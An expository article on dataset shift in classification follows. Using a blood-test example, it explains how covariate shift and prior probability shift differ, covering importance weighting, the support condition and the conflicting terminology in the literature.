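# Covariate shift and prior probability shift: what each assumes stays fixed, and what follows

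## Source and target distributions and the two ways to factorise them

Dataset shift is a mismatch between a predictive model's training data and the data it is used on. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate it with two hospitals. They use the age and cholesterol of patients in Budapest to fit a straight line that separates those with heart disease from those without, then apply the line to patients in Long Beach, California. The Long Beach patients are older, and the line fits them badly.

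Covariate shift and prior probability shift are the two best-known assumptions about what stays the same between the source and target distributions. Each holds one part of the probability distribution fixed. Covariate shift fixes the probability of each outcome given what one observes, and prior probability shift fixes the distribution of observations among cases with a given outcome.

### A population in four numbers

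Suppose a blood test for a disease gives a score that is either high or low. In the population behind one hospital's records, 20% of people are ill. The score is high for 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. The feature, written X, is what the hospital observes about a person, here the score (many texts say "covariate"). The label, written Y, is what the hospital wants to predict, here whether the person is ill or healthy. When a label can take only a few values, each value is called a class.

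Multiplication gives each combination's share of the population. People who are ill and score high make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the other ill people make up 0.02. People who are healthy and score high make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the other healthy people make up 0.64.

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Healthy | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |

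The four inner numbers are the joint distribution of X and Y. They give one probability for each combination and add up to 1. The totals are the marginal distributions, each of which describes one variable alone. They are called marginal because people write them in the margins of the table (Orloff and Bloom, 2014, *Joint Distributions, Independence*). The marginal probability of a class, such as 0.20 for "ill", is also called the class prior. For a continuous score, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums, but the rest of the reasoning stays the same.

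Rescaling one row or one column to add up to 1 gives a conditional distribution. High scorers are 0.34 of the population, and 0.18 of the population is both high-scoring and ill, so P(ill | high) = 0.18/0.34 = 0.529, where the bar means "given". Similarly, P(ill | low) = 0.02/0.66 = 0.030. These are posteriors, the probabilities of a class given the features. Rescaling the rows instead gives back the original numbers, P(high | ill) = 0.9 and P(high | healthy) = 0.2, which come from the class-conditional distributions, the distributions of the features within each class.

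People often confuse P(high | ill) with P(ill | high). In this example, nine in ten ill people score high, but only a little over half of high scorers are ill, because healthy people are four times as numerous and their false positives make up nearly half of all high scores. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* sets out the medical terms for these probabilities: P(high | ill) is the test's sensitivity and P(low | healthy), here 0.8, is its specificity, while P(ill | high) and P(healthy | low) are its positive and negative predictive values.

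### The same table, taken apart twice

Since a conditional probability is a joint probability divided by a marginal one, multiplying back by the marginal returns the joint. One can do this by column or by row:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

In the lecture notes *Joint distributions*, Zito calls this "two identities for the price of one". For the disease table, the identities give the following, with posteriors rounded to three places.

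| Combination | Posterior × share with that score | Class-conditional × class prior | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, high | 0.529 × 0.34 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Ill, low | 0.030 × 0.66 | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Healthy, high | 0.471 × 0.34 | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Healthy, low | 0.970 × 0.66 | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |

Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(X) gives Bayes' theorem, P(Y | X) = P(X | Y)P(Y)/P(X), which lets us calculate the test's predictive value from its sensitivity.

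The table's four probabilities must add up to 1, so either factorisation can specify the whole table with three numbers. For P(Y | X)P(X), these are the marginal probability 0.34 and the posteriors 0.529 and 0.030. For P(X | Y)P(Y), they are the class prior 0.20 and the class-conditional probabilities 0.9 and 0.2.

As long as the population stays the same, the choice between the two factorisations is a matter of convenience. Amos Storkey makes this point in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model of P(Y | X) can predict well in a static world even if the label produced the features. Storkey warns that this good performance is no evidence that the model will survive a change in the population. When the population does change, it matters which factor changed.

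### Dataset shift

Call the joint distribution behind the training examples the source distribution, P, and the joint distribution of the cases on which people use the model the target distribution, Q. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the two:

$$P(X,Y) \neq Q(X,Y).$$

They recommended the term "dataset shift", from the 2009 volume, and wrote partly because the existing vocabulary irritated them. Earlier authors had called the same basic idea "concept drift", "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining", so a researcher who searched for one name missed work that used the others. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift (2026)*, which is about pooling patient-level records with summary statistics from elsewhere, still uses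 the same definition, though many authors now write "distribution shift".

The definition is broad enough to cover both a difference too small to notice and one that ruins a model. It also does not distinguish a change in which people appear in the data from a change in what their measurements mean.

Such differences can be large in intensive care data. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared 216,536 stays from one Swiss and two American patient cohorts. Between 18 and 29 of the 48 measurements that vary over a stay differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum, depending on which two cohorts were compared. With this many patients, even small differences can be statistically significant. The two American cohorts had medium or large differences on seven measurements,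 while the Swiss cohort differed that much from one American cohort on 18 and from the other on 16.

They also trained neural networks to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in one cohort and tested them in another. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random case of sepsis above a random case without it; guessing scores 0.5. A convolutional network trained on the Swiss data scored 0.665 on MIMIC-IV, one of the American cohorts, while the same kind of network trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.750. On eICU, the other American cohort, the Swiss-trained network scored 0.610 and one trained on eICU scored 0.702. The comparison of measurements covers only the features. It proves that the joint distributions differ, since equal joints would have equal marginals, but it doesn't show whether the relationship between the measurements and sepsis also changed.

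### Labels on one side only

The usual reason for leaving that open is a lack of labels. Kouw and Loog point out that one can usually collect unlabelled data from the place where a model will be used, but labels are harder to get. For example, a laboratory can score a thousand blood samples long before anyone knows which donors are ill.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) states the standard setting in P and Q notation. The learner has pairs of features and labels from the source, but only features from the target. Tasche also supposes that both samples are so large that one can treat P, the source distribution, and Q(X), the target distribution of the features, as known exactly. This is unrealistic, but it removes sampling error, so whatever remains unknown will stay unknown however many more samples arrive. The two quantities of interest are Q(Y |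 X), for predicting the label of each new case, and Q(Y), the class proportions in the target. Sometimes only the proportions are needed, as when a health service plans how many beds to provide.

Suppose the blood test is then used in a second region, where the laboratory finds that 55% of scores are high, compared with 34% in the first. Nobody there has a diagnosis yet, and we want to know what share of these people is ill.

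| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | ? | ? | ? |
| Healthy | ? | ? | ? |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

One doctor might suppose that the disease is more common in the second region, another that the population there is older and that the test runs high in older people. The totals at the bottom of the table fit both explanations. The table has three free numbers and the unlabelled scores supply only one, so we can split each column between ill and healthy in any proportion. An illness rate of 5% fits the scores, and so does one of 95%. Tasche calls the general problem ill-posed because unlabelled data cannot distinguish between two target distributions with the same distribution of features. The labelled source records describe P in full, but we cannot use them to determine the share of ill people in the second region without an assumption that relates Q to P.

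### The importance weight

A convenient way to write any such tie is as a ratio. With p(x, y) and q(x, y) for the source and target probability of the same case (or its density, on a continuous scale), the importance weight is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)},$$

with w set to 0 where p is 0. A weight of 2 means that a combination is twice as common in the target as in the source.

Its use rests on a single identity. Let f(x, y) be any quantity that depends on a case, and write $E_P[f]$ for its average over the source distribution and $E_Q[f]$ for its average over the target. Then

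$$E_Q[f] = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,f(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,f(x,y) = E_P[w f].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by p. The right-hand side is an average over source cases, for which the hospital has labels. If f is 1 for ill people and 0 for everyone else, the weighted average is the share of ill people in the target. If f is 1 whenever a classifier is wrong, it is the classifier's error rate in the target. Given the weights, the hospital could compute either from its old records by multiplying each record's f by its weight and taking the mean.

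Weighting by a ratio of distributions predates machine learning. In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kimura and Hino (2024) connect it to importance sampling, citing work from 1951. In importance sampling, a statistician estimates an average over a distribution that is hard to sample from by drawing from an easier one and weighting each draw by the ratio of the first distribution to the second. The statistician can usually calculate this ratio, but here one of its two terms is missing.

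The blood test shows how much is missing. Taking f to be 1 for high scores, and then 1 for low scores, gives two equations:

$$0.18\,w(\text{high, ill}) + 0.16\,w(\text{high, healthy}) = 0.55,$$

$$0.02\,w(\text{low, ill}) + 0.64\,w(\text{low, healthy}) = 0.45.$$

Dividing the target shares, 0.55 and 0.45, by the source shares, 0.34 and 0.66, gives an average weight of about 1.62 for high-scoring source cases and about 0.68 for low-scoring ones. These averages require no assumption about the kind of shift. But the share of ill people in the target is 0.18 w(high, ill) + 0.02 w(low, ill), and calculating it requires the separate weights for ill and healthy people that make up those averages. Estimating the full ratio from data would require labels from both the source and the target, as Kouw and Loog note.

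### The support condition

The derivation divides by p(x, y), so it needs p to be positive wherever q is:

$$q(x,y) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p(x,y) > 0.$$

The support of a distribution is the set of cases with positive probability. The support condition requires that every case that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The source may contain cases that never occur in the target, and these receive a weight of 0. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) uses a more general version of the condition, absolute continuity, which also covers labels on a continuous scale.

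Suppose the first hospital had kept no records of healthy people with high scores, while in the second region they are 30% of the population. The average weight over the source cases is then 0.70 instead of 1, and no adjustment to the weights can make up for the missing 30%, because the source has no cases from that group to weight. A classifier could misclassify all of those people without changing the weighted error rate.

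Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that, in general, the identity holds when the two supports match or the source support is wider. If a part of the target with positive probability lies outside the source support, the weighted source average of any strictly positive loss underestimates the true target loss for every classifier. They consider this situation common, for instance when a class has several subclasses and the training data lack some of them. In a toy example, the target occupies four squares of a grid and the training data occupy only the two on the left. The weighted classifier happens to extend correctly into the unseen squares with one arrangement of the classes, but fails completely with another.

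In the blood test, every target table meets the condition because all four source cells are positive. The condition is much harder to meet with dozens of measurements, and Tasche calls it "a rather strong assumption". It is also hard to check, because unlabelled target data can reveal a score that never occurred in the source, but not a familiar score paired with a label it never had in the source.

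Even where the condition holds, the ratio w still depends on both the features and the label, and the target data contain only the features. According to *Learning under Target Shift (2026)*, covariate shift and prior probability shift have received attention because they simplify this ratio. Under covariate shift, w depends only on the features, and under prior probability shift, it depends only on the label.

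## The two definitions and which distributions change

Each assumption keeps the conditional factor of one factorisation fixed and lets the marginal factor change. In terms of p and q, the definitions are:

| | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ | $q(x) \neq p(x)$ |
| Prior probability shift | $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$ | $q(y) \neq p(y)$ |

The equalities hold for every feature value x and every label y, while the inequalities need to hold only for some values. In the blood test example, under covariate shift, people with high scores have the same 52.9% chance of illness in both populations, but the proportion of people with high scores differs. Under prior probability shift, 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people score high in both populations, but the proportion of people who are ill differs.

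Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave the definitions in this form, but restricted covariate shift to problems where the features determine the label, and prior probability shift to problems where the label produces the features. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche drops this causal restriction and defines both shifts by probabilities alone.

The fixed conditional cancels in the importance weight, leaving q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift and q(y)/p(y) under prior probability shift. Conversely, Tasche proves that, given the support condition, a weight that depends only on the features implies covariate shift, and one that depends only on the label implies prior probability shift.

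### Conditional probabilities for cases that never occur

Requiring the source and target to have the same posterior p(y | x) at every x makes little sense. Calculating p(y | x) involves dividing by p(x), so the source posterior is undefined for a score that never occurs in the source. On a continuous scale, every single score has probability zero. Mathematicians therefore define conditional probabilities only "almost surely", meaning they ignore any set of values whose total probability is zero. Two versions of the posterior can differ on such a set and both be correct.

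Tasche avoids this by asking for one function that serves both distributions. Covariate shift relates P and Q if, for every set G of labels, there is a single function $\eta_G$ of the features, with values between 0 and 1, such that

$$P[Y \in G \mid X = x] = \eta_G(x) \ \text{ for } P\text{-almost every } x,$$

$$Q[Y \in G \mid X = x] = \eta_G(x) \ \text{ for } Q\text{-almost every } x.$$

The definition of prior probability shift swaps the roles of features and labels. For every set H of feature values, the same function $\gamma_H(y)$ must give the probability of H among cases with label y in both the source and the target. Because G and H are sets, the definitions also work for labels on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure. An earlier version in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) covered only two classes.

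The 2026 definitions don't state that the marginals differ, but this follows from Tasche's initial assumption that P and Q differ, because two distributions with the same conditional factor can differ only in the marginal.

The stricter form also shows that covariate shift guarantees little when the source and target don't overlap. Suppose age is one of the features, everyone in the hospital's records is under 50, and everyone in the target is over 60. We can then build $\eta_G$ from the source posterior below 50 and the target posterior above 60, whatever those posteriors are. The two populations satisfy the definition of covariate shift, yet we can learn nothing about the new patients from the records. The fixed posterior is informative only where the source and target share feature values, which is why Tasche adds the support condition as a separate assumption.

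Some standard illustrations of covariate shift use training and test inputs that barely overlap. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. Hardly any cartoon could pass for a photograph, so P(Y | X) is the same for both mainly because there are almost no images on which they could disagree. If the classifier does well on cartoons, it is because photographs and cartoons of cats have features in common, which the definition of covariate shift does not require.

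### Where the terms come from

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined "covariate shift" for the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper is about settings such as sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariate follows one distribution in the observations and another in the whole population. In the definition that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote from it, the only stated condition is that the two densities of the covariate differ.

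In a comment at the end of the 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalls a Tokyo workshop where the statistician Shun-ichi Amari asked a speaker why covariate shift was called that. Shimodaira, who was in the audience, answered that he had thought of the term to make a title. He took the question as a sign that his attempt to indicate the context "was a failure". He also pointed out that statisticians had long known that a sampling mechanism can change the distribution of a sample, and had discussed this under names such as "incomplete data" and "selection bias". Covariate shift was a special case simple enough to solve cleanly.

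Storkey's chapter in the same volume compares covariate shift with prior probability shift. His example of covariate shift is using a person's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will have lung cancer some years later. A ban on smoking in public changes how much people smoke, but may not change the risk for someone with given habits. His example of prior probability shift is a spam filter that models the words in spam and in legitimate mail separately, then combines the two models using Bayes' theorem. If the proportion of spam changes, the filter's probabilities are wrong even if the distribution of words in each kind of mail stays the same.

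Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues turned these descriptions into formal definitions. They also renamed "concept drift" to "concept shift" to match the other two terms.

### What else has to change

Each definition specifies whether two of the four distributions change. The following covers all four for a problem with two classes, where "overlap" means that some feature values occur in both classes.

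| | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Must change | May change, and usually does | Cannot change | Must change if the classes overlap; otherwise may change |
| Prior probability shift | Must change unless the features are unrelated to the label | Must change | Must change if the classes overlap; otherwise cannot change | Cannot change |

Take covariate shift first. The target's class prior is the average of the posteriors over the target's features:

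$$q(y) = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\,q(x).$$

If 50% of people score high in the target, compared with 34% in the source, the share of people who are ill rises from 0.20 to 0.5 × 0.529 + 0.5 × 0.030 = 0.280.

The prior stays the same only if the changes cancel, as they do in one example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues. The source features form two equal bell curves centred on −2 and 2, and in the target the centres move to −1 and 1. The probability of one class rises from near 0 on the left to near 1 on the right, symmetrically about 0, so each class makes up half of the population both before and after the shift.

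To find the class-conditional distributions under covariate shift, apply Bayes' theorem in the target:

$$q(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,q(x)}{q(y)} = p(x \mid y)\;\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\;\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

When half of all people score high, P(high | ill) rises from 0.9 to 0.946 and P(high | healthy) rises from 0.2 to 0.327. A doctor comparing the two hospitals would find that the test was more sensitive and much less specific in the one where half score high, although the probability of illness given each score is the same in both.

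The class-conditional distributions could stay the same only if the last two ratios cancelled for every feature value that occurs in the class. That is impossible for overlapping classes (see the section on joint cases below). Even without overlap, the class prior and the class-conditional distributions cannot both stay the same, because together they determine P(X), which has changed (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*).

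Under prior probability shift, the feature distribution is a mixture of the fixed class-conditional distributions in new proportions. For two classes, labelled 1 and 0, the change is

$$q(x) - p(x) = \big(q(1) - p(1)\big)\,\big(p(x \mid 1) - p(x \mid 0)\big).$$

The first bracket is not zero, since the class priors differ. The second bracket is zero everywhere only if both classes have the same feature distribution, in which case no classifier could tell them apart. If the share of ill people rises from 20% to 40%, the share of high scores rises from 34% to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%.

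With three or more classes, the feature distribution can stay the same when the class shares change, even if the distribution differs from class to class. Suppose that the score is high for 90% of people with disease A, 10% of people with disease B and 50% of people with disease C. If the three shares go from 25%, 25% and 50% to 40%, 40% and 20%, half of all people score high both times, so the change could not be detected from the scores alone. But the probability that a high scorer has disease A rises from 0.45 to 0.72.

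The posterior is the entry that causes most trouble. For two classes, Bayes' theorem is simplest in odds, the ratio of the two classes' probabilities:

$$\frac{q(1 \mid x)}{q(0 \mid x)} = \frac{q(1)}{q(0)} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid 1)}{p(x \mid 0)}.$$

Under prior probability shift the likelihood ratio is fixed, so a change in the class priors multiplies the posterior odds by the same factor for every x. If the rate of illness rises from 20% to 40%, the prior odds rise from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. The chance that a high scorer is ill then rises from 0.529 to 0.75, and the chance for a low scorer rises from 0.030 to 0.077. Only posteriors of exactly 0 or 1 stay the same, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity by 2.67 leaves them unchanged.

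P(Y | X) changes with the priors even when the disease and the test stay the same. González and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to read the digits 0 to 9 and then receives only zeros and ones. They first write that P(Y | X) is the same in both sets because the relationship between image and digit has not changed, but then correctly conclude that a change in the priors does change the posteriors. A careless stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 in the first set must be a 1 in the second, which contains no sevens.

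### Concept shift

Concept shift is a change in the conditional distribution. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays fixed when the features determine the label, and as a change in P(X | Y) while P(Y) stays fixed when the label produces the features. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. A model that has learned one region's name will be wrong in another.

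The marginal P(X) must stay fixed to distinguish concept shift from most cases of prior probability shift. Some earlier definitions of concept shift included any change in P(Y | X), which would cover almost every prior probability shift. Even with P(X) fixed, the two can overlap. In the example with three diseases, P(X | Y) and P(X) stay fixed while P(Y) and P(Y | X) change, which fits the equations for both. Only the causal condition in the 2012 definitions distinguishes the two shifts in this case.

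Moreno-Torres and colleagues also list shifts in which a conditional distribution and its matching marginal both change. They thought these shifts were rarer than the others and considered them "impossible to solve" at the time.

### The best classifier

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best classifier is the one with the lowest possible error rate. This is the Bayes classifier, which predicts whichever class has the higher posterior. For the blood test, it predicts "ill" for a high score, since 0.529 is above one half, and "healthy" for a low one.

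Under covariate shift the posteriors stay the same, so this rule remains the best one for every feature value that the source covers. If some errors are weighted more heavily than others, the best rule for those weights also stays the same, provided that the weights don't change. The error rate can still rise if more people have scores that are harder to classify. This rule is wrong for 47.1% of high scorers and 3.0% of low scorers, so its error rate is 18% in the source and 25% in a target where half of all people score high. Retraining on this score could not reduce the 25%.

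Under prior probability shift, the best rule can change. If only 10% of people are ill, 9% of the population are ill with a high score and 18% are healthy with a high score, so a high scorer is ill with probability one third. The best rule is now to call everyone healthy, which is wrong for 10% of people, whereas the old rule would be wrong for 19%.

Someone who still uses the source posteriors can get the same result by moving the threshold. In the 2009 volume, Matthias Hein derives the new threshold. In terms of class priors, it is

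$$\gamma = \frac{p(1)/q(1)}{p(1)/q(1) + p(0)/q(0)},$$

and the best rule predicts class 1 when the source posterior is above γ. If the priors don't change, γ is one half. When illness falls from 20% to 10%, it is 2/(2 + 0.889) = 0.69, and the source posterior of 0.529 for a high score no longer reaches it. Hein notes that the formula is the same as the one for unequal costs. Here, the fall in illness has the same effect on the threshold as a rule that a false alarm costs 2.25 times as much as a missed case.

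Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate both kinds of shift with a single continuous feature. For prior probability shift, the two classes form bell curves with variance 0.5, centred on −1.5 and 1.5. At first the classes are equally common, and the best boundary is at 0. When the right-hand class grows to 80% of cases, the best boundary moves left to about −0.23. Because the classes barely overlap, moving the boundary lowers the error rate only from 1.7% to 1.3%.

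Their illustration of covariate shift also shows the best boundary moving, which should not happen. They start with the same two curves, one for each class, and move the right-hand curve from 1.5 to 0.5. They state that P(Y | X) stays the same, but if it did, the two classes would still be equally likely at 0, and 0 would still be the best boundary, however the distribution of features changed. Many of the cases under the moved curve that fell to the left of 0 would belong to the left-hand class.

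The boundary can move only if the posterior, P(Y | X), changes. If the relocated curve still consists entirely of the right-hand class, the best boundary is at −0.5, halfway between the centres, and the probability of the right-hand class at −0.25 rises from 0.18 to 0.73. The illustration therefore doesn't fit the paper's definition of covariate shift. P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays fixed, which is the paper's definition of concept shift for problems where the label produces the features.

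Covariate shift can hurt a classifier through its training. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) write in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that the optimal classifier is theoretically unchanged, but a learner that minimises its average error on the source may still end up with a biased one. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved boundary will fit best where the source has most of its cases. If the cases move, a different line is best, even though the curve has not moved. Shimodaira's 2000 paper was about models that are too simple in this sense.

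### When both definitions hold at once

If both definitions hold, their two expressions for the importance weight must agree:

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

for every pair of feature value and label that can occur in the source. Suppose that every feature value occurs with every class. We can then change x while keeping y, or change y while keeping x, and the weight stays the same throughout. A constant weight must be 1, because weights average to 1 over the source. The source and target are then identical and there is no shift at all.

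With two classes, a single feature value with positive probability in both is enough to force q(1)/p(1) and q(0)/p(0) to be equal. Both ratios must then be 1, since each pair of class priors adds up to 1. In the blood test, ill and healthy people can both score high, so any change in the population violates at least one of the two assumptions. This also proves the entries for overlapping classes in the table above.

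The exception is a problem in which the features determine the class. González and colleagues use an example with one feature, distributed uniformly over one interval for positive cases and over a separate interval for negative cases. If the proportion of positive cases changes, the feature is still uniform over the same interval within each class, so P(X | Y) is fixed. Each value also still belongs to the same class with certainty, so P(Y | X) is fixed. The change is therefore both a prior probability shift and a covariate shift.

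González and colleagues wanted separate categories for their experiments, so they ruled this case out by counting a change as covariate shift only if P(X | Y) also changes. Most other authors don't use this convention, and someone who faces such a problem doesn't need it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that one can then choose the more convenient method. This is often a method for prior probability shift, since it works with a few classes instead of images with thousands of pixels.

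If the features fully determine the label, P(Y | X) must stay fixed, but P(X | Y) can still change. Suppose that any picture of a dog is recognisably a dog, and that puppies make up a larger share of the dogs in the target than in the source. P(Y | X) is the same, but the distribution of pictures within the class "dog" has changed, so this is covariate shift and not prior probability shift.

Both definitions can hold even when the features don't fully determine the class. Suppose the classes are wolves, huskies and lorries, and some wolves look just like huskies in pictures but nobody could mistake either for a lorry. If lorries become more common, while the ratio of wolves to huskies and the mix of pictures within each class stay the same, both definitions hold. The weight has one value for all the animals and another for the lorries.

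### Selection as a cause

Each shift has a simple mechanism that produces it exactly. Suppose that the source is a selection from the target population, and let s(x, y) be the chance that a case with features x and label y gets into the source. Then

$$p(x,y) = \frac{s(x,y)}{\bar{s}}\;q(x,y), \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{\bar{s}}{s(x,y)},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average chance over the target. If the chance depends only on the features, so does the weight, and the result is covariate shift. If it depends only on the label, the result is prior probability shift. A chance that is the same for everyone produces no shift.

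We can check this on the blood test by treating the original table as the target population. If we discard half of the low scorers' files without looking at the diagnoses, 18 of every 34 high scorers are still ill. If we instead discard three quarters of the healthy people's files at random, half of the remaining people are ill. The share of healthy people who score high is still 20%, but the probability that a high scorer is ill rises to 18/22 = 0.82.

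Statisticians call selection on the features alone "missing at random". Moreno-Torres and colleagues added the term "missing at random-class" for selection on the label alone. A bank that approves loans based on an application form selects on the features, and it learns who repays only from the applicants it approved. But if the bank follows a fixed rule, some applicants have no chance of a loan, so the source contains nobody like them and the support condition fails.

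Selection on the label is often deliberate. Researchers who study a rare disease may recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and Hein notes that engineers also balance classes to better estimate the boundary between them. Selection can also be accidental, as in Hein's example of an income questionnaire that rich people are less likely to answer. This is selection on the label alone if income is what the researcher wants to predict and nothing else affects who answers.

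Either shift can have causes other than selection. Selection can only remove cases, so whatever occurs in the source must also occur in the target, and no case can be more than a fixed number of times as common in the source as in the target. Neither definition includes these restrictions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore object to the earlier use of "sample selection bias" as another name for covariate shift.

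### Conflicting usage

The terminology is still not uniform. According to González and colleagues, prior probability shift alone has gone by at least seven other names, including "label shift", "target shift", "prior shift", "global drift" and "class-prior change". The different names are harmless as long as authors use them to mean the same thing.

Both names have been used with conflicting meanings. Cieslak and Chawla wrote in 2009 that covariate shift has occurred when P(Y | X) changes, whereas the usual definition keeps it fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, including Chawla, quoted this as an example of the confusion they hoped to end. But in their own paper, the formal definition of prior probability shift fixes P(X | Y), while the list in the conclusion fixes P(Y | X). With P(Y | X) fixed, P(Y) can change only if P(X) does, so every case that fits the version in the conclusion would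 be a covariate shift. Later authors follow the formal definition.

Other definitions mention only the change in P(Y) and leave out the condition that makes it useful, which is that P(X|Y) stays fixed. The 2012 review quotes a paper that defined its subject as a "change in class distributions". Gabetni and colleagues use "semantic shift" for any difference in P(Y) between training and test data, mainly thinking of test images from classes the model has never seen. They want models to ignore covariate shift and react to semantic shift. But covariate shift usually changes P(Y) too. When half of all people score high on the blood test and P(Y|X) stays fixed, the share of ill people rises from 20% to 28%, so this change would count as both covariate shift and semantic shift.

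Unless P(X | Y) is fixed, we can't tell from a change in the class priors what the cases in each class look like. González and colleagues warn that not every change in P(Y) is a prior probability shift, and their experiments include several that aren't. One is what they call "local covariate shift", which they illustrate with plankton. Ecologists often group species into broader classes, and one class may grow because a single species in it has multiplied. The mix of species within the class then changes, and P(X | Y) changes with it. If the ecologists had labelled the species separately, this would be an ordinary prior probability shift. The word "covariate" is only approximately right, since P(Y | X) also changes wherever the growing species resembles plankton from another class. González and colleagues accept that P(Y | X) may not stay fixed in extreme cases.

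Their example of covariate shift with fixed class priors, a damaged sensor, needs similar care because the damage can change P(Y | X) as well as the distribution of readings. If a damaged thermometer reads two degrees too low, a reading of 37 now comes from a patient whose temperature is 39, so the probability of illness given that reading has gone up.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students instead. The chapter calls the result "extreme covariate shift", but it doesn't meet the chapter's own definition, because P(Y | X) changed. In the start-up's data, blood that looked old almost always came from an ill person, while among the men who would take the test, much of it would come from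 healthy ones. Healthy students' blood also differs from that of healthy older men, so P(X | Y) changed too, and the problem isn't prior probability shift either.

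## Why one fixed conditional makes the target distribution recoverable

In the second region, 55% of people score high on the blood test and nobody has a diagnosis. The scores alone are consistent with almost any share of people being ill. Either assumption, covariate shift or prior probability shift, leaves only one possible share, provided that one further condition holds.

### Counting the unknowns

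Suppose that the features take m different values and the label takes k. The target distribution is then a table of mk probabilities that add up to 1, so it has mk − 1 free numbers. Unlimited unlabelled data give the probability of each feature value, which accounts for m − 1 of them. The rest are still unknown:

$$(mk-1)-(m-1)=m(k-1).$$

These unknowns describe how the probability of each feature value divides among the k classes. For the blood test, there are two.

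Under covariate shift, the missing target posteriors equal the source posteriors. There are k − 1 of these for each of the m feature values, or m(k − 1) in all, and they can all be taken directly from the labelled source data without solving any equations.

Under prior probability shift, the source data give the distribution of features within each class, and only the k − 1 class priors are unknown. They must satisfy

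$$q(x)=\sum_y q(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

for every x. This gives m − 1 equations, since the last one follows from the others. With 1,000 feature values and three classes, there are two unknowns and 999 equations. The surplus equations can contradict one another, in which case the assumption is false.

Tasche points out that the definitions of covariate shift and prior probability shift fully specify the source and target distributions, and gives this as the reason so many papers study these two shifts.

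### Two answers for the second region

Under covariate shift, 52.9% of high scorers and 3.0% of low scorers are ill in both regions, so

$$Q(\text{ill})=0.55\times 0.529+0.45\times 0.030=0.305.$$

Under prior probability shift, 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people score high in both regions. If q is the share of ill people in the second region, then

$$0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.55,$$

which gives q = 0.5. Each assumption also lets us fill in the rest of the table.

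| Second region | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, high score | 0.291 | 0.45 |
| Ill, low score | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| Healthy, high score | 0.259 | 0.10 |
| Healthy, low score | 0.436 | 0.40 |
| Share of people who are ill | 0.305 | 0.50 |
| P(ill given high) | 0.529 | 0.818 |
| P(ill given low) | 0.030 | 0.111 |
| P(high given ill) | 0.955 | 0.9 |
| P(high given healthy) | 0.372 | 0.2 |

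Both columns are consistent with everything the hospital and the laboratory know, and each is the only solution under its own assumption. In a region of 100,000 people, the columns differ by about 19,500 patients. The best rule is still to call high scorers ill and low scorers healthy, but it is wrong for 27% of people under covariate shift and 15% under prior probability shift. More unlabelled scores would not help choose between the columns.

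A third approach, counting every high scorer as ill, gives 55%, which is too high in either case. Tasche warns that under covariate shift there is no reason to expect the share of cases a classifier assigns to a class to equal the true share, unless the classifier is perfect.

### How the importance weight simplifies

The fixed conditional also simplifies the importance weight. To see this, factorise the top and bottom of q(x, y)/p(x, y) in the same way. Under covariate shift,

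$$w(x,y)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,q(x)}{p(y\mid x)\,p(x)}=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

because the two posteriors are equal. Under prior probability shift,

$$w(x,y)=\frac{q(x\mid y)\,q(y)}{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}=\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

because the two class-conditional probabilities are equal.

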